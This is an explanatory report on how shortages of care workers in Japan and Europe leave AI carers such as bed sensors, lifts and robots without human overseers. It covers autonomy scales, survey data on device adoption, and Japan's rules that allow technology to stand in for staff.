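# Overseeing AI carers when there are too few humans to supervise them

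## Why does a shortage of carers also leave machines without overseers?

People who can no longer manage daily life alone need long-term care, which is help over months or years with washing, dressing, eating, getting in and out of bed and using the toilet. Neither Japan nor the European Union has enough paid carers to give this help in care homes and people's own homes. Care providers have started to buy machines to fill part of the gap, such as sensors under the mattress that send an alert when a resident gets up, motorised lifts, robots that patrol corridors at night and programs that hold a conversation. An *AI carer* is any robot, sensor system or conversational program that does part of a carer's work and chooses some of its own actions.

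The designers of these machines assume that someone on the staff, the *overseer*, will watch them, judge their alarms and step in when something goes wrong. In a care home the overseer is usually the carer on shift, who also has to wash and turn residents. The home bought the machine because it could not find enough carers, so it is also short of overseers.

### The shortage in figures

Japan's health ministry adds up prefectures' estimates of how many care workers they will need. The latest totals, in 厚生労働省's *介護分野の最近の動向* (2026), a set of ministry slides on recent trends in care, are 2.4 million workers in 2026 and 2.72 million in 2040. Japan had about 2.15 million in 2022, so it had to add about 63,000 a year to meet the 2026 figure. Instead, the headcount fell to about 2.126 million in 2023 and stayed there in 2024, while the number of people who qualify for care or support rose from 6.97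 million in 2022 to 7.2 million in 2024. In February 2026 Japan had 3.96 care vacancies for every applicant, compared with 1.13 across all occupations, and Tokyo had almost eight care vacancies per applicant.

Home-visiting jobs are the hardest to fill. 凤凰网's *日本百岁老人突破10万，长寿社会的另一面* (2026), a Chinese news feature on ageing in Japan, reports a survey by a Japanese care-work foundation for fiscal 2025. In the survey, 65.8% of providers were short of staff, and 82.9% reported a shortage of home visitors.

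Germany had about 1.8 million care workers in 2025, including hospital nurses, according to the newest official count, the Federal Employment Agency's *Arbeitsmarktsituation in Pflegeberufen* (Beckmann and Suttner, 2026). About half work part-time, so they amount to roughly 1.3 million full-time workers. The Federal Statistical Office thinks the country could need 2.15 million care workers in 2049, a quarter more than in 2024. The size of the shortage is much less certain. Eppers (2024), in *Der Pflegearbeitsmarkt im demografischen Wandel*, compared two scenarios for the supply of carers with the expected demand, and Medi-Karriere reports the office's resulting gap for 2049 as 280,000 to 690,000 people. *DPT25 Factsheet Pflege* (2025), from the German nursing council (Deutscher Pflegerat), puts the extra need at 39% more workers in residential homes and 60% more in home care.

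The number of people in Germany counted as needing care rose from 2.9 million in 2016 to about 6.0 million in 2024, but the government's council of economic advisers attributes most of that increase to a wider legal definition (Sachverständigenrat Wirtschaft, 2026).

Germany mainly lacks trained people. In 2025 there were 57 unemployed nurses for every 100 registered vacancies for qualified nurses, but 2,131 people looking for work for every 100 vacancies for helpers without care training. So a home can probably find somebody to go to a room when an alarm sounds, but it is much harder to find somebody who can tell whether the alarm means a stroke.

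EU-wide totals depend heavily on who counts as a care worker. *The long-term care sector* (Cantalupi, D'Occhio and colleagues, 2026) counts a little over 3.2 million in 2024, including nurses, healthcare assistants, home carers and a few other professions, but leaving out cooks, cleaners and some live-in domestic workers. Imserso (2026), Spain's institute for older people and social services, gives 9.4 million for 2023, up from 6.9 million in 2008, apparently by counting everyone who works in the sector. More than 40% of the 3.2 million are 50 or over, and the share of people who depend on care is projected to rise by more than 41% between 2022 and 2040. The European Social Policy Analysis Network's *Addressing knowledge gaps in relation to the long-term care workforce* lists labour shortages as a major challenge in every member state. Skills are also short in the rest of Europe, where few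 healthcare assistants have the specialised competencies that long-term care needs, according to the European Labour Authority's *Occupational fiche Analysis of health care assistants* (2026).

Japan has made technology an explicit part of its response to the shortage. 厚生労働省's *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* (2026), a set of ministry slides on care-technology policy, sets a target of 20% less working time by 2040. Cutting 2.72 million workers by a fifth would leave about 2.18 million, which is close to the workforce Japan already has. If the plan works, there will be almost no spare staff time, and every hour staff spend looking after the machines will reduce the time saved. Germany is less far along. Beckmann and Suttner mention AI and robotics as possible relief and add that very few applications are in practical use, though their source for this is a 2023 blog post.

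### What an overseer does

Suppose a bed sensor in a care home sends an alert at three in the morning that the woman in room 12 has left her bed. Overseeing that one event takes five steps.

1. Notice. The alert has to reach somebody who is awake and has the phone or screen in view. If the sensor has come unplugged there is no alert at all, and the log looks the same as on a quiet night.
2. Interpret. She may be on her way to the toilet, as she is every night. She may be on the floor. She may be asleep at the edge of the mattress, where the sensor cannot detect her.
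3. Decide. Go at once, finish with the man in room 4 first, or leave it.
4. Reach the person.
5. Act. Steady her, check for a broken hip, call an ambulance. When the machine itself is the trouble, acting can mean getting someone out of a lift that has stopped halfway up.

Noticing, interpreting and deciding depend on information, so a nurse in another town can do them if she can see the room and read the resident's notes, and software can do part of them. Some cases still need someone to examine the resident in person before anyone can say what is wrong. Reaching the resident always requires somebody nearby, and so do most actions, such as lifting a resident off the floor. But someone far away can halt a robot, talk to a frightened resident through a loudspeaker or call an ambulance.

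*Response time* runs from the machine's alert, or from its failure if there was no alert, to the arrival of a person who can help. Better software can shorten the early part. The rest depends on how far away the nearest free carer is, which is a corridor's length in a care home and a car journey in home care. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare appears to accept this, since it requires homes that want to use a lighter staffing rule to arrange emergency cover, mainly from staff who live nearby.

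### Levels of autonomy

How much of this work is left to the overseer depends on the machine's *level of autonomy*, meaning how much of the sensing, deciding and acting it does without a person's approval. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale, which has ten levels, in a 1978 study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless a person vetoes the action within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then reports what it did. At level 8 it reports only on request, at level 9 only when its own program calls for a report, and at level 10 it acts without regard to people.

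A single number is too coarse for most machines, because a machine can do one part of a job alone and leave another part entirely to people. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided a task into four functions, each with its own range from fully manual to fully automatic. Care has examples of all four:

- Gathering information: a sensor under the mattress records movement and breathing.
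- Analysing it: software estimates from a sensor reading that a resident will soon need the toilet.
- Deciding: a program ranks three simultaneous alerts and sends the carer to one room first.
- Acting: a motorised lift raises a resident out of bed.

A threshold in the mattress sensor's software determines which movements produce an alert, and no person approves the decision not to send one. This makes the sensor less harmless than it looks, even though it gathers information without human help and never touches the resident.

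Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation "can impose new coordination demands on the human operator", and they proposed judging a design first by its effects on people's workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and loss of skills. Researchers disagree about how well such models predict those effects. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, report that the models were of little use in predicting performance. Sheridan himself remarked that people had taken the ten levels more seriously than anyone expected. The scale is still useful for describing what a machine does, but it cannot determine how many carers a home needs.

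For staffing, the most important division is between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, a person approves each action, which engineers call having a human "in the loop". If no carer is free, the lift stays down and the resident waits. That is unpleasant and sometimes dangerous, but the home will hear about it. The labour required is also easy to see, because every approval takes up somebody's time and twice as many machine actions need twice as many approvals.

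From level 6 upward, the person only watches and can intervene, which engineers call being "on the loop". This takes far less staff time on an ordinary day and accounts for most of the hoped-for saving. But if the overseer is busy, the machine carries on, and the record may not show that nobody was watching. A level 6 robot might, for example, allow thirty seconds for a veto. If the only carer on the floor is in the middle of washing somebody, they can't use the veto, and the robot is in practice at level 7. The shortage has raised the robot's autonomy without anyone changing a setting.

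### From a ratio to people in the building

A *staffing ratio* is the number of residents a rule allows for each full-time equivalent carer or nurse. A *full-time equivalent* is the hours of one full-time worker, however many people work them. Japan's basic rule for care homes is three residents to one full-time equivalent, counting nurses and care workers together. A home staffed at this ratio has far fewer than one carer present for every three residents at any given time.

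At a ratio of 3 to 1, a home with sixty residents needs 20 full-time-equivalent staff. At 40 hours each, they work 800 hours a week. Residents need care for all 168 hours of the week, so on average 800 ÷ 168, or 4.8, staff are present at a time, which is one for every twelve or thirteen residents.

If holidays, illness and training take up 15% of the hours, an assumption for illustration, 680 hours remain and the average number of carers on duty drops to about 4. Homes also schedule more carers in the daytime, when residents get up, eat and bathe. With two carers on each ten-hour night shift, nights use 140 hours a week, and the other 540 hours provide about 5.5 carers at a time during the day. Each night carer has thirty residents.

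Many Japanese homes do better than the rule. The ministry's technology slides give average staffing for three kinds of home, and the same sum, before leave, turns each average into people present:

| Residents per full-time equivalent | Full-time equivalents for 60 residents | Average number present |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (basic rule) | 20 | 4.8 |
| 2.6 (private homes with care) | 23.1 | 5.5 |
| 2.2 (geriatric health facilities) | 27.3 | 6.5 |
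| 2.0 (special nursing homes) | 30 | 7.1 |

A small cut in the staffing ratio therefore matters less by day than it seems to, but it may matter a lot at night. Japan now allows some homes that use technology to have 0.9 full-time equivalents per three residents instead of 1. In the sixty-resident home, that reduces the number of carers on duty from 4.8 to 4.3. Taking this half a person from the morning shift is a modest loss, but taking it from the night shift may leave one carer instead of two for much of the week.

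Carers on shift are also not always free to oversee a machine. When a heavy resident needs two people to turn him, both night carers are in one room and nobody is free to oversee the machines caring for the other fifty-nine residents. When one carer takes a break, only one is left. A machine can get a prompt response only if a carer is free, and staffing ratios don't measure how many are.

### The circle, and two ways out of it

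A care home that buys machines because it has too few carers relies on those same carers to oversee them, so it is short of overseers too. More machines can make this worse, since each brings its own alerts and ways of failing.

A machine can ease the shortage if it needs less oversight than it saves in labour. Suppose machines take over a fifth of the 800 weekly hours in the sixty-resident home. That saves 160 hours a week, or about 23 minutes per resident per day. If each alert takes a carer five minutes, between four and five extra alerts per resident per day use up the entire saving. Only extra work counts, since a carer who answers a true alarm would have had to help that resident anyway.

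Counting the hours saved also makes machines look more helpful than they are. A machine may save a carer twenty minutes at breakfast but need an overseer at three in the morning, and the carer cannot move the saved time to the night. Somebody has to be within reach all night even if the machine needs her for only five minutes. To reduce the night shift safely, a machine must be able to work unattended for a while, which is a much stricter requirement than saving time on average.

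The other option is to bring in oversight from elsewhere, such as a remote centre, relatives, neighbours or an emergency service. This can work even if the total amount of human labour doesn't fall, provided the overseers are people the home could never have hired as carers. It can also hide how much labour is involved. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults*, Yamamoto, Mayer and colleagues (2026) present social robots as a response to the shortage of carers. They had 35 people aged 70 or over, none with diagnosed dementia, talk to a small humanoid robot and to a human partner, and found no significant difference in overall stress. They conclude that such robots can relieve carers of structured tasks such as health surveys. But the robot followed a script, and an experimenter in a separate room picked each of its replies. This is a normal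 method for studying how people react to a robot, but as a staffing arrangement it would require one full-time overseer per machine and save no labour until software could take over that person's job.

One person overseeing twenty care homes remotely would reduce the number of staff needed to notice problems, interpret them and decide what to do. But she could not go to a resident's room herself, so any plan for remote oversight has to specify who will go and how long it will take them to get there.

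## What do care machines in Japan and Europe do on their own?

Most of the machines that Japanese care homes use every day monitor residents and pass information to staff. Machines that touch residents are rarer and almost always work beside a carer. Humanoid robots, which get most of the press coverage, are still being tested.

### What Japanese homes have bought

Japan's government keeps a list of the care technologies it wants to promote. The version in an August 2026 paper from the health ministry (厚生労働省) ranges from lifting and bathing aids to software for planning meals. It has no category for robots that clean floors or deliver things, so surveys based on the list don't count them.

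In autumn 2025, Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (厚生労働省) sent a questionnaire about these technologies to 19,606 care services and received 6,875 responses. The table shows some of the results it presented in March 2026. The first column of figures covers 2,565 residential and overnight services. The other two cover services of every kind that own the device, including day care and home visiting.

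| Type of machine | Residential services that have it | Owners who have stopped using it | Median price of one device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring sensors | 47.2% | 1.8% | ¥150,000 |
| Bathing aids | 26.2% | 2.7% | ¥2,667,000 |
| Transfer aids (for lifting people) | 15.8% | 18.7% | ¥474,000 |
| Mobility aids | 4.4% | 11.8% | ¥500,000 |
| Communication devices | 2.9% | 18.8% | ¥250,000 |
| Toileting aids | 2.2% | 12.8% | ¥330,000 |

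The share of these services with sensors rose from 30.0% in fiscal 2022 to 47.2% three years later. Only software for care records is more common, at 56.4%.

A French news analysis, Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026), gives quite different figures, with 66.7% of residential facilities using a bed sensor every day and 9.1% using a transfer aid. It attributes these to a survey of 8,955 facilities by Japan's Care Work Foundation, carried out as of 1 October 2025 and published in July 2026. The share of facilities using sensors daily can't exceed the share that own them, so the two surveys must have counted different facilities or different devices. The mix of facilities probably explains much of the gap. The ministry's group includes small group homes for people with dementia. About 60% of these homes had at least one of the technologies surveyed,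 compared with about 90% of special nursing homes. In both surveys, sensors are far more common than transfer aids.

A home that "has sensors" may have them in only a few rooms. Among the 2,769 services that had bought sensors, 32.9% could monitor every resident individually and 52.1% could monitor only part of the home. Multiplying the 32.9% by the share of services that had bought sensors suggests that perhaps one residential service in six has a sensor for every resident. That may be too high, because the 32.9% includes services that claim technology-related payments, which the ministry deliberately oversampled.

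Home care has hardly any of this equipment. In the survey, 3.1% of home-visiting services reported monitoring sensors, 2.4% transfer aids and 0.7% communication devices. The survey may miss sensors that families bought themselves. Still, home care seems to have the fewest machines in the care system, even though it has the worst shortage of workers.

### What a sensor decides

A *monitoring sensor* is a bed, ceiling or camera device that detects a resident's movement, sleep or vital signs and alerts staff. A common kind lies under the mattress and registers small changes in pressure. Software separates breathing from larger movements and estimates whether the resident is asleep, awake, sitting up or out of bed. Other devices work from across the room. In a study of a small humanoid robot, Yamamoto and colleagues tracked people's heart rates without attaching anything to the body, using a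 radar unit that detects slight chest movements.

Staff typically choose what should trigger an alert, such as sitting up for a resident who often falls, or leaving the bed for a steadier one. The software then applies that rule all night without needing anyone's approval, and sends a message to a phone or screen when the trigger occurs. It can only call a person, and can't help the resident back into bed or find out why she got up.

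More depends on the software's judgment when carers don't look in anyway. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare asked 2,705 services that use sensors about residents who need visits at night. Regular rounds continued in 77.6% of the services. Another 20.0% had no regular rounds and visited rooms case by case, such as when a sensor reacted. Many of the services that kept regular rounds had reduced them. Of all 2,705 services, 35.8% had made rounds less frequent and 20.8% had limited which residents or areas the rounds covered.

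Suppose carers in one home check on residents every two hours at night. A resident who falls without triggering the sensor then lies on the floor for two hours at most, and for one hour on average. In a home with the same sensor and settings but no rounds, she may lie there until morning, because carers come only when the sensor alerts them.

Newer sensors monitor toileting and eating. In *'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은*, the Korean journalist 서 (2026) described several shown at a care-equipment fair in Tokyo in October 2026. The bed maker Paramount Bed showed a device that detects a bowel movement in an incontinence pad, and a tablet that records visits to the toilet. Both share data with the company's sleep-monitoring system, so a carer can see sleep and toileting together. PLIMES, a company founded by University of Tsukuba researchers, showed a small neck sensor that records vibrations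 while a person eats. An AI program picks out the sounds of swallowing, and a specialist then compares them with video of the meal and adjusts the person's food or way of eating.

A carer has to change a soiled pad within minutes, but the swallowing data from the neck sensor can wait for a specialist, who can even be in another town. Because the neck sensor creates no work at night, it helps a home with too few night carers more than its modest function suggests.

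### Why lifting machines did not spread

The government's list distinguishes transfer aids that a carer wears from those that stand on the floor. A wearable aid adds force as the carer bends and lifts. A floor-standing aid holds the resident's weight in a sling or on a padded support while the carer steers. Many of these machines don't choose any actions themselves, so they are more like power tools than AI carers.

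According to slides that Japan's health ministry (厚生労働省) issued in June 2026, a transfer aid can reduce the staff needed for a transfer from two to one. On a night shift with two carers, this leaves one free to answer alarms. But the other must stay for the whole transfer. If she has to leave halfway, the machine can only go into a *fallback state*, the condition a machine enters when it cannot continue. For a lift, this usually means that it stops moving or lowers the resident, who then waits for someone to come back.

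Engineers at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, tried to go further with ROBEAR, a robot with sensors and strong arms for moving people from bed to wheelchair and helping them stand, but it remained a prototype.

Cost is a poor explanation for the slow spread of lifting machines, or transfer aids. According to Actu Alt Plus, Japan's regional care fund pays up to 300,000 yen towards most devices and up to 1 million yen towards a transfer or bathing robot. A transfer aid costs about three times as much as a sensor, but a home needs a sensor for every bed and can share a transfer aid among many residents. At median prices, sensors for sixty beds cost 9 million yen, while three transfer aids cost about 1.4 million. Bathing aids are the most expensive devices in the table, with or without the subsidy, yet more homes have bathing aids than transfer aids.

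Subsidies also didn't steer homes mainly towards sensors. Among services still using the machines, 43.7% of those with transfer or mobility aids gave a subsidy as one reason for buying them, compared with 40.4% of those with sensors. Carers had proposed 49.2% of the transfer and mobility purchases but only 33.9% of the sensor purchases, so general hostility from staff doesn't explain the difference either.

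Of the services that had bought no technology, 67.9% blamed the purchase price. Price seems to have more effect on whether a home buys technology than on which machine it chooses.

The more likely explanation is how the machines fit into a shift. Nearly a fifth of the services that bought a transfer aid have stopped using it, while fewer than one in fifty have stopped using sensors. To use a lift, a carer has to fetch it, position it and secure the resident. On a busy morning she may be quicker lifting by hand, though this strains her back. A sensor under the mattress needs no such preparation, and it also works at night, when each carer looks after the most residents and can see the fewest of them. Hardly any services abandon bathing aids, which also need a carer but usually stay in the bathroom, where staff bring residents anyway.

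Public money may now widen the gap. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare is concentrating its support on monitoring sensors, record-keeping software and intercoms because it considers them proven to save working time. Under the current programme, national and prefectural governments pay four-fifths of the cost and the provider pays the rest.

### Robots that fetch, patrol or keep people company

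A delivery robot usually carries a map of the building, measures distances with lasers or cameras, plans its route and stops for obstacles. A person loads it and chooses the destination, and it then runs without help until it arrives or gets stuck. Cleaning robots work in much the same way. Both can operate with this little supervision because their jobs are narrow and stopping is usually safe, although someone could trip over a robot that has stopped in a dark corridor.

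Yamamoto and colleagues describe how Lio, a one-armed wheeled robot from the Swiss company F&P Robotics, delivers items in care homes, patrols at night, and processes its data on board to protect residents' privacy. A patrolling robot brings a sensor to places that have none, such as a corridor or a lounge. If it finds someone on the floor, though, a carer still has to come, just as with a bed sensor.

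Paro, a Japanese companion robot shaped like a baby seal, responds to touch and sound with small movements and cries. Danish care homes were among its early users. Studies of people with dementia have found improvements in mood and engagement. Paro makes no decisions about care. It can occupy a resident while a carer is elsewhere, but it cannot watch over her or alert staff if she is in pain.

Navel, from the German company Navel Robotics, is 72 centimetres tall and has wheels and animated eyes. In the laboratory study by Yamamoto and colleagues, it drove into the room on a prepared program, followed people's faces and made eye contact without help. The hidden experimenter chose only its words, so Navel was not autonomous in conversation, which was the part supposed to relieve carers.

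GARMI, a two-armed robot on wheels from the Technical University of Munich, is a research platform for helping older people at home and letting doctors examine them remotely. It is at the trial stage, and care homes cannot order it for immediate use.

It is hard to find out how many of these four robots are in daily use in Europe, which staff on a shift supervise them, or how many homes kept them after a trial. Yamamoto and colleagues say that socially assistive robots, which help mainly through conversation and company, are not yet widespread in older people's care because users need thorough training beforehand and ethical and practical questions remain.

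Few care providers in Japan, where Paro was invented, use companion robots either. Only 2.9% of residential services have a communication device, and Actu Alt Plus reports that only 1.0% of providers of all kinds use a conversation robot every day. Buyers in the ministry's survey mostly wanted to improve the quality of care. Of the 191 services that had bought a communication device, 22 felt it had achieved none of their aims.

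### What large language models have changed

Older companion robots chose from scripted replies. Newer ones use *foundation models*, large general-purpose AI models that learn from huge collections of text, images and other data. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) reviews what these models have added to care robots. In most cases, they added conversation to an existing robot. Speech recognition turns the resident's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a synthetic voice reads it out. The software that moves the robot is largely unchanged.

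Care robots have become better at conversation. In a geriatric day unit, developers added the language model Vicuna-13B to a social robot and refined the system over several rounds. Its usability score rose from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100, and its acceptability score from 15.4 to 22.5 out of 30. The robot also failed less often to understand people. Other robots have led five weeks of cognitive exercises in a retirement home or told stories adapted to a listener's abilities. These studies mostly measure whether people take part and enjoy the activities, and there is little evidence yet that the robots improve health.

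Perception has advanced much less. Some robots track faces, estimate emotions or use a webcam, but mainly to adjust what they say next. Physical help is rarer still. In one system for people who need help with eating, a language model interprets spoken preferences and passes them to a feeding robot, which can perform only a limited set of actions. Qiu and colleagues found no robot that could continuously observe its surroundings, work out a person's state and respond with new physical actions. A robot may therefore talk fluently about a resident's bad hip but be unable to see that she is about to stand up.

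Part of this account is out of date. The review's examples of bad conversation include an experiment in which GPT-3.5, OpenAI's language model from 2022, interrupted older Swedish adults, repeated itself and gave outdated information. The models of late 2026 are far stronger. But a better language model won't fix every failure, because some come from the microphone or the robot's design. Accents, noisy rooms and poor hearing also cause trouble. In a comparison of a smart speaker, a face on a tablet and a robot in dementia care, people talked readily to all three, but the robot was harder to use because they had to remember a name to activate it. Forgetting the name is only a nuisance during a quiz, but it could prevent somebody with dementia from calling for help.

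It is often unclear when these systems would call a carer. Qiu and colleagues report that few studies systematically describe failures or explain how a carer should step in when the system is uncertain. Some systems switch to a safe stock reply when they cannot interpret what a person has said. This keeps the system from saying something harmful, but it doesn't tell a carer that the resident was trying to say something unless the designers add a separate alert.

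Automated telephone check-ins raise the same problem at a greater distance. A program rings an older person at a set time, asks a few questions and passes on the answers. The closest system in the review is a voice assistant that collects older adults' symptoms and writes summaries for clinicians, who read them later and decide what to do. The delay is fine for a sore knee but dangerous for chest pain, so a check-in service needs a rule for urgent answers. It also needs a rule for unanswered calls, because the person may have fallen or gone shopping, and the program cannot determine which unless a neighbour, relative or paid worker can go and look.

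### Humanoids and the people behind them

Japan wants 10 million AI robots in its workplaces by 2040, when its population will probably be almost 11 million smaller (Udinmwen, 2026, *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040*). The target covers the whole economy and is separate from the health ministry's 20% goal for care.

Humanoids have reached a few hospitals. In a trial at Juko Osu Hospital in Nagoya, a robot called D1, which has a humanlike upper body on wheels, carried dishes on a tray. A simpler delivery robot can do this too, but it needs someone to load the tray in the kitchen and someone to set the meal down in front of the patient. D1's arms become worthwhile if it can do those steps itself.

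At the Tokyo fair, an employee of Enactic remotely controlled the company's robot, Ena, while 서 watched it shake out a T-shirt, spread it on the floor, fold it, unzip a bag, put the shirt in and close the zip. This is difficult for a machine because cloth never lies the same way twice. Enactic is still testing Ena and teaching it cleaning and laundry, so that carers can leave it the chores that don't need a carer.

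Remote control at this stage can have a legitimate purpose. Developers often guide a robot by hand or from a distance to record examples from which it can learn. The operator may become unnecessary as the robot improves, or may remain a permanent part of the service. If operators remain, a country running 10 million robots at once would need a million of them, even if each operator handled ten robots.

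A buyer watching such a demonstration needs to ask how many minutes of operator time each hour of robot work requires, and what the robot does if it loses its connection while holding something.

### The machines on the scale of autonomy

The table uses Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which runs from level 1 (fully manual) to level 10 (fully autonomous). The levels are approximate, and each applies only to the function named beside it. The bed sensor has the highest level of the machines in wide use. It reports only when its own program calls for a report, which is the definition of level 9.

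| Type | Stage of use | What it does unaided | When it needs a person | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring sensors | Routine in Japan | Measures movement or vital signs and selects which events to report | Whenever it sends an alert | 9 for alerts; no physical action |
| Transfer and bathing aids | Routine in a minority of Japanese homes | Supplies force once a carer starts it | Throughout | 1 for most lifting |
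| Delivery and cleaning robots | On the market; numbers uncertain | Plans a route and avoids obstacles | For loading, and when it is stuck | 7 for movement |
| Companion robots such as Paro | In use, but uncommon in Japan | Responds to touch and sound | To bring it, clean it and notice distress | 10, but only for small gestures and sounds |
| Conversational AI | Mostly studies and trials | Interprets speech and composes replies | Often unclear; some systems send summaries to clinicians | 7 or 8 for replies |
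| Humanoids | Trials and demonstrations | Varies; Ena's laundry demonstration relied on an operator | Throughout, when under remote control | 1 under remote control; uncertain for D1 |

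## How far does Japan let technology stand in for staff?

Japan's government sets the fees for long-term care and normally revises them every three years. It also sets minimum staffing levels. A home that falls below the minimum loses part of its fees, and a home that exceeds it can claim a *supplement*, an extra payment for meeting set conditions. Since 2018 some homes have been able to use sensors to make up for missing staff hours, at first only to qualify for a supplement and later also to meet the minimum.

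The rules differ between four kinds of home. Special nursing homes take people with heavy care needs. Health facilities for older people focus on rehabilitation, often after a hospital stay. Private homes with care are commercial or non-profit residences with their own care staff. Dementia group homes consist of small households, called units, of five to nine people.

### From a supplement to the minimum

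Japan's first step, in 2018, was very small. Special nursing homes could already claim a supplement if they had one more worker at night than the minimum. The health ministry (厚生労働省) lowered this to 0.9 of an extra worker for homes that had sensors for at least 15% of their residents and a committee to oversee the sensors' safe use.

In 2021 the ministry lowered the 15% threshold to 10% and let homes with a sensor for every resident claim the supplement with 0.6 of an extra worker. It also cut minimum night staffing by a fifth in conventional special nursing homes, which are not divided into small units. The minimum fell from two workers to 1.6 for homes with 26 to 60 residents, from three to 2.4 for those with 61 to 80, and from four to 3.2 for those with 81 to 100. It stayed at one for homes with up to 25 residents.

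In 2024, Japan extended the reduced staffing minimum to health facilities for older people, again excluding those divided into units. That year it also gave private homes with care an exception that applies to the whole day.

| Year | Home and rule | Ordinary requirement | With technology | Residents who need a sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Special nursing homes, night supplement | 1 extra worker | 0.9 | 15% |
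| 2021 | Same supplement | 1 extra worker | 0.9 | 10% |
| 2021 | Same supplement | 1 extra worker | 0.6, or 0.8 if the home also uses the reduced minimum | 100% |
| 2021 | Conventional special nursing homes with 26–60 residents, night minimum | 2 workers | 1.6 | 100% |
| 2024 | Health facilities for older people, night minimum | 2 workers | 1.6 | 100% |
| 2024 | Dementia group homes, night supplement | 1 extra worker | 0.9 | 10% |
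| 2024 | Private homes with care, overall ratio | 1 full-time equivalent per 3 residents | 0.9 | 100% |

A conventional special nursing home with fifty residents used to need three night workers to earn the supplement, two for the minimum and one extra. With all these concessions, it needs 2.4, made up of 1.6 for the minimum and 0.8 extra.

The 2021 revision also allowed some homes to employ fewer trained staff. To claim one supplement, homes had needed one certified care worker for every six residents. Those that used several kinds of device, including transfer aids, now needed only one for every seven. They could therefore have fewer of the people best placed to judge what an alert means, which is a part of the overseer's job that a bed sensor can't do.

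### What is six-tenths of a night worker?

Homes count the 0.6 of a worker in hours. In its 2021 notice on night staffing, the ministry told them to meet the requirement each day and to count hours by a method from a 2000 notice. That method treats the night as a sixteen-hour window that includes 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. One worker must be there throughout, though several people can take turns. The remaining 0.6 is 9.6 hours (0.6 × 16) of a second worker's time, which the home may split up.

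If the window runs from 5 p.m. to 9 a.m., the home could have a second worker until 9:48 p.m., when residents are going to bed, and again from 4:12 a.m., when they start getting up. For the 6.4 hours in between, when emergencies can be just as serious, one person would be alone with as many as sixty residents. The older notice asks homes to try to put the extra hours where they are most needed, which for most homes probably means the busy evening and morning.

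A special nursing home with more than sixty residents must always have at least two night workers present. When the ministry extended the reduced minimum to health facilities in 2024, it required only one worker to be present at all times, even in facilities with more than sixty residents. A health facility with a hundred residents can therefore leave one worker alone for part of the night.

Under the 2021 notice, homes using the reduced staffing minimum may not simply abolish night rounds, and must decide on rounds for each resident according to that resident's condition. This rule does not cover the many homes that have sensors but keep ordinary staffing.

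### What a home must do before it cuts staff

The 2024 exception for private homes with care is the most elaborate of these rules. The health ministry set out the procedure in a March 2024 notice to prefectures and municipalities.

A home needs a sensor in every room that alerts staff when a resident is leaving or has left the bed. All care workers on the same shift must use headsets or a similar tool, such as a workplace chat program, to communicate with each other. The home also needs software that handles care records from entry to later use, so that nobody has to copy notes from paper.

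This definition of a sensor is narrow. A device that reports bed exits satisfies it, even if it can't detect a fall in the bathroom or a resident choking in the dining room. The home must also explain the sensor to the resident or family and obtain consent, and it may switch the sensor off if they wish. This is reasonable as a protection of privacy, but the notice doesn't limit how many sensors can be off before the home has to restore its staffing. A home can therefore count as fully equipped while some residents have neither an active sensor nor the usual number of carers.

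The home then has to reorganise the work. It might spread out tasks that pile up at certain hours, or set aside times when particular carers do nothing but help residents. It can also hire assistants to make beds, clean and set out meals, or pay an outside firm to do some of this.

A committee supervises the change. Managers can't run it alone, since its members must include people who give care. They have five things to check:

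1. Residents' safety and the quality of care. The committee uses sensor data to check that residents' condition is holding up, considers regular rounds for those at particular risk, and analyses accidents and near misses that result from using the devices.
2. The strain on staff, including stress, breaks, overtime and any hours of the day when the load has become excessive.
3. Emergency cover. The home names staff who can come in when called, within about thirty minutes.
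4. The devices. Staff check them for faults at a fixed time each day, and the manufacturer inspects them periodically.
5. Training, which covers the devices, past incidents and the new division of work.

Thirty minutes is soon enough for some emergencies, such as a night worker falling ill or a resident needing someone to go with her to hospital. It is far too long for a resident who is choking, and a long time for one lying on the floor with a broken hip.

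The home then runs a trial of at least three months. It must keep its normal staffing throughout, but some of the staff wait in the building without working, ready to help if something goes wrong, while the others try to manage without them. This protects residents well during the experiment, and staffing rules rarely require anything like it.

Keeping backup staff on site also makes the trial easier than normal operation. A carer who knows that a colleague is sitting downstairs will probably feel less anxious than one whose nearest help is half an hour away. The ministry didn't require homes to record how often the backup staff had to step in, although that would be the most direct evidence of whether the smaller team was big enough.

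If the results are good enough, the home files them with the local authority that licenses it. The home may then reduce staffing to the level it tried out, but it needs a new trial to go lower. The committee continues to meet at least every three months, and the home repeats the measurements every year. The authority checks the committee's minutes and can ask for the underlying survey forms.

### Four tests, none of them on accidents

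A home has to pass four tests, each comparing the situation before the trial with the situation after it.

- Care workers must spend a larger share of their working time on direct care. They record what they do for five days, and the home sorts the time into direct care, indirect work, spare time, and breaks or waiting.
- Residents' wellbeing and functioning must not get worse. The home uses the WHO-5, a set of five questions about mood with a maximum score of 25, and a scale of everyday and cognitive abilities.
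- Care workers' average monthly hours must fall, and so must their overtime.
- Care workers' psychological strain must not get worse. The home measures it with an eighteen-question stress scale, and asks about motivation after the trial.

The home has to survey all its residents and care workers. It can't pick a few contented ones.

This list doesn't include accidents, so a home doesn't fail if they increase. The committee has to analyse accidents, but only those that result from the use of the devices. If a resident falls because the sensor was faulty, the committee clearly has to look into it. But if the sensor works and she falls because the only free carer was two floors away, the cause is staffing, and the committee could decide that the case is outside its task.

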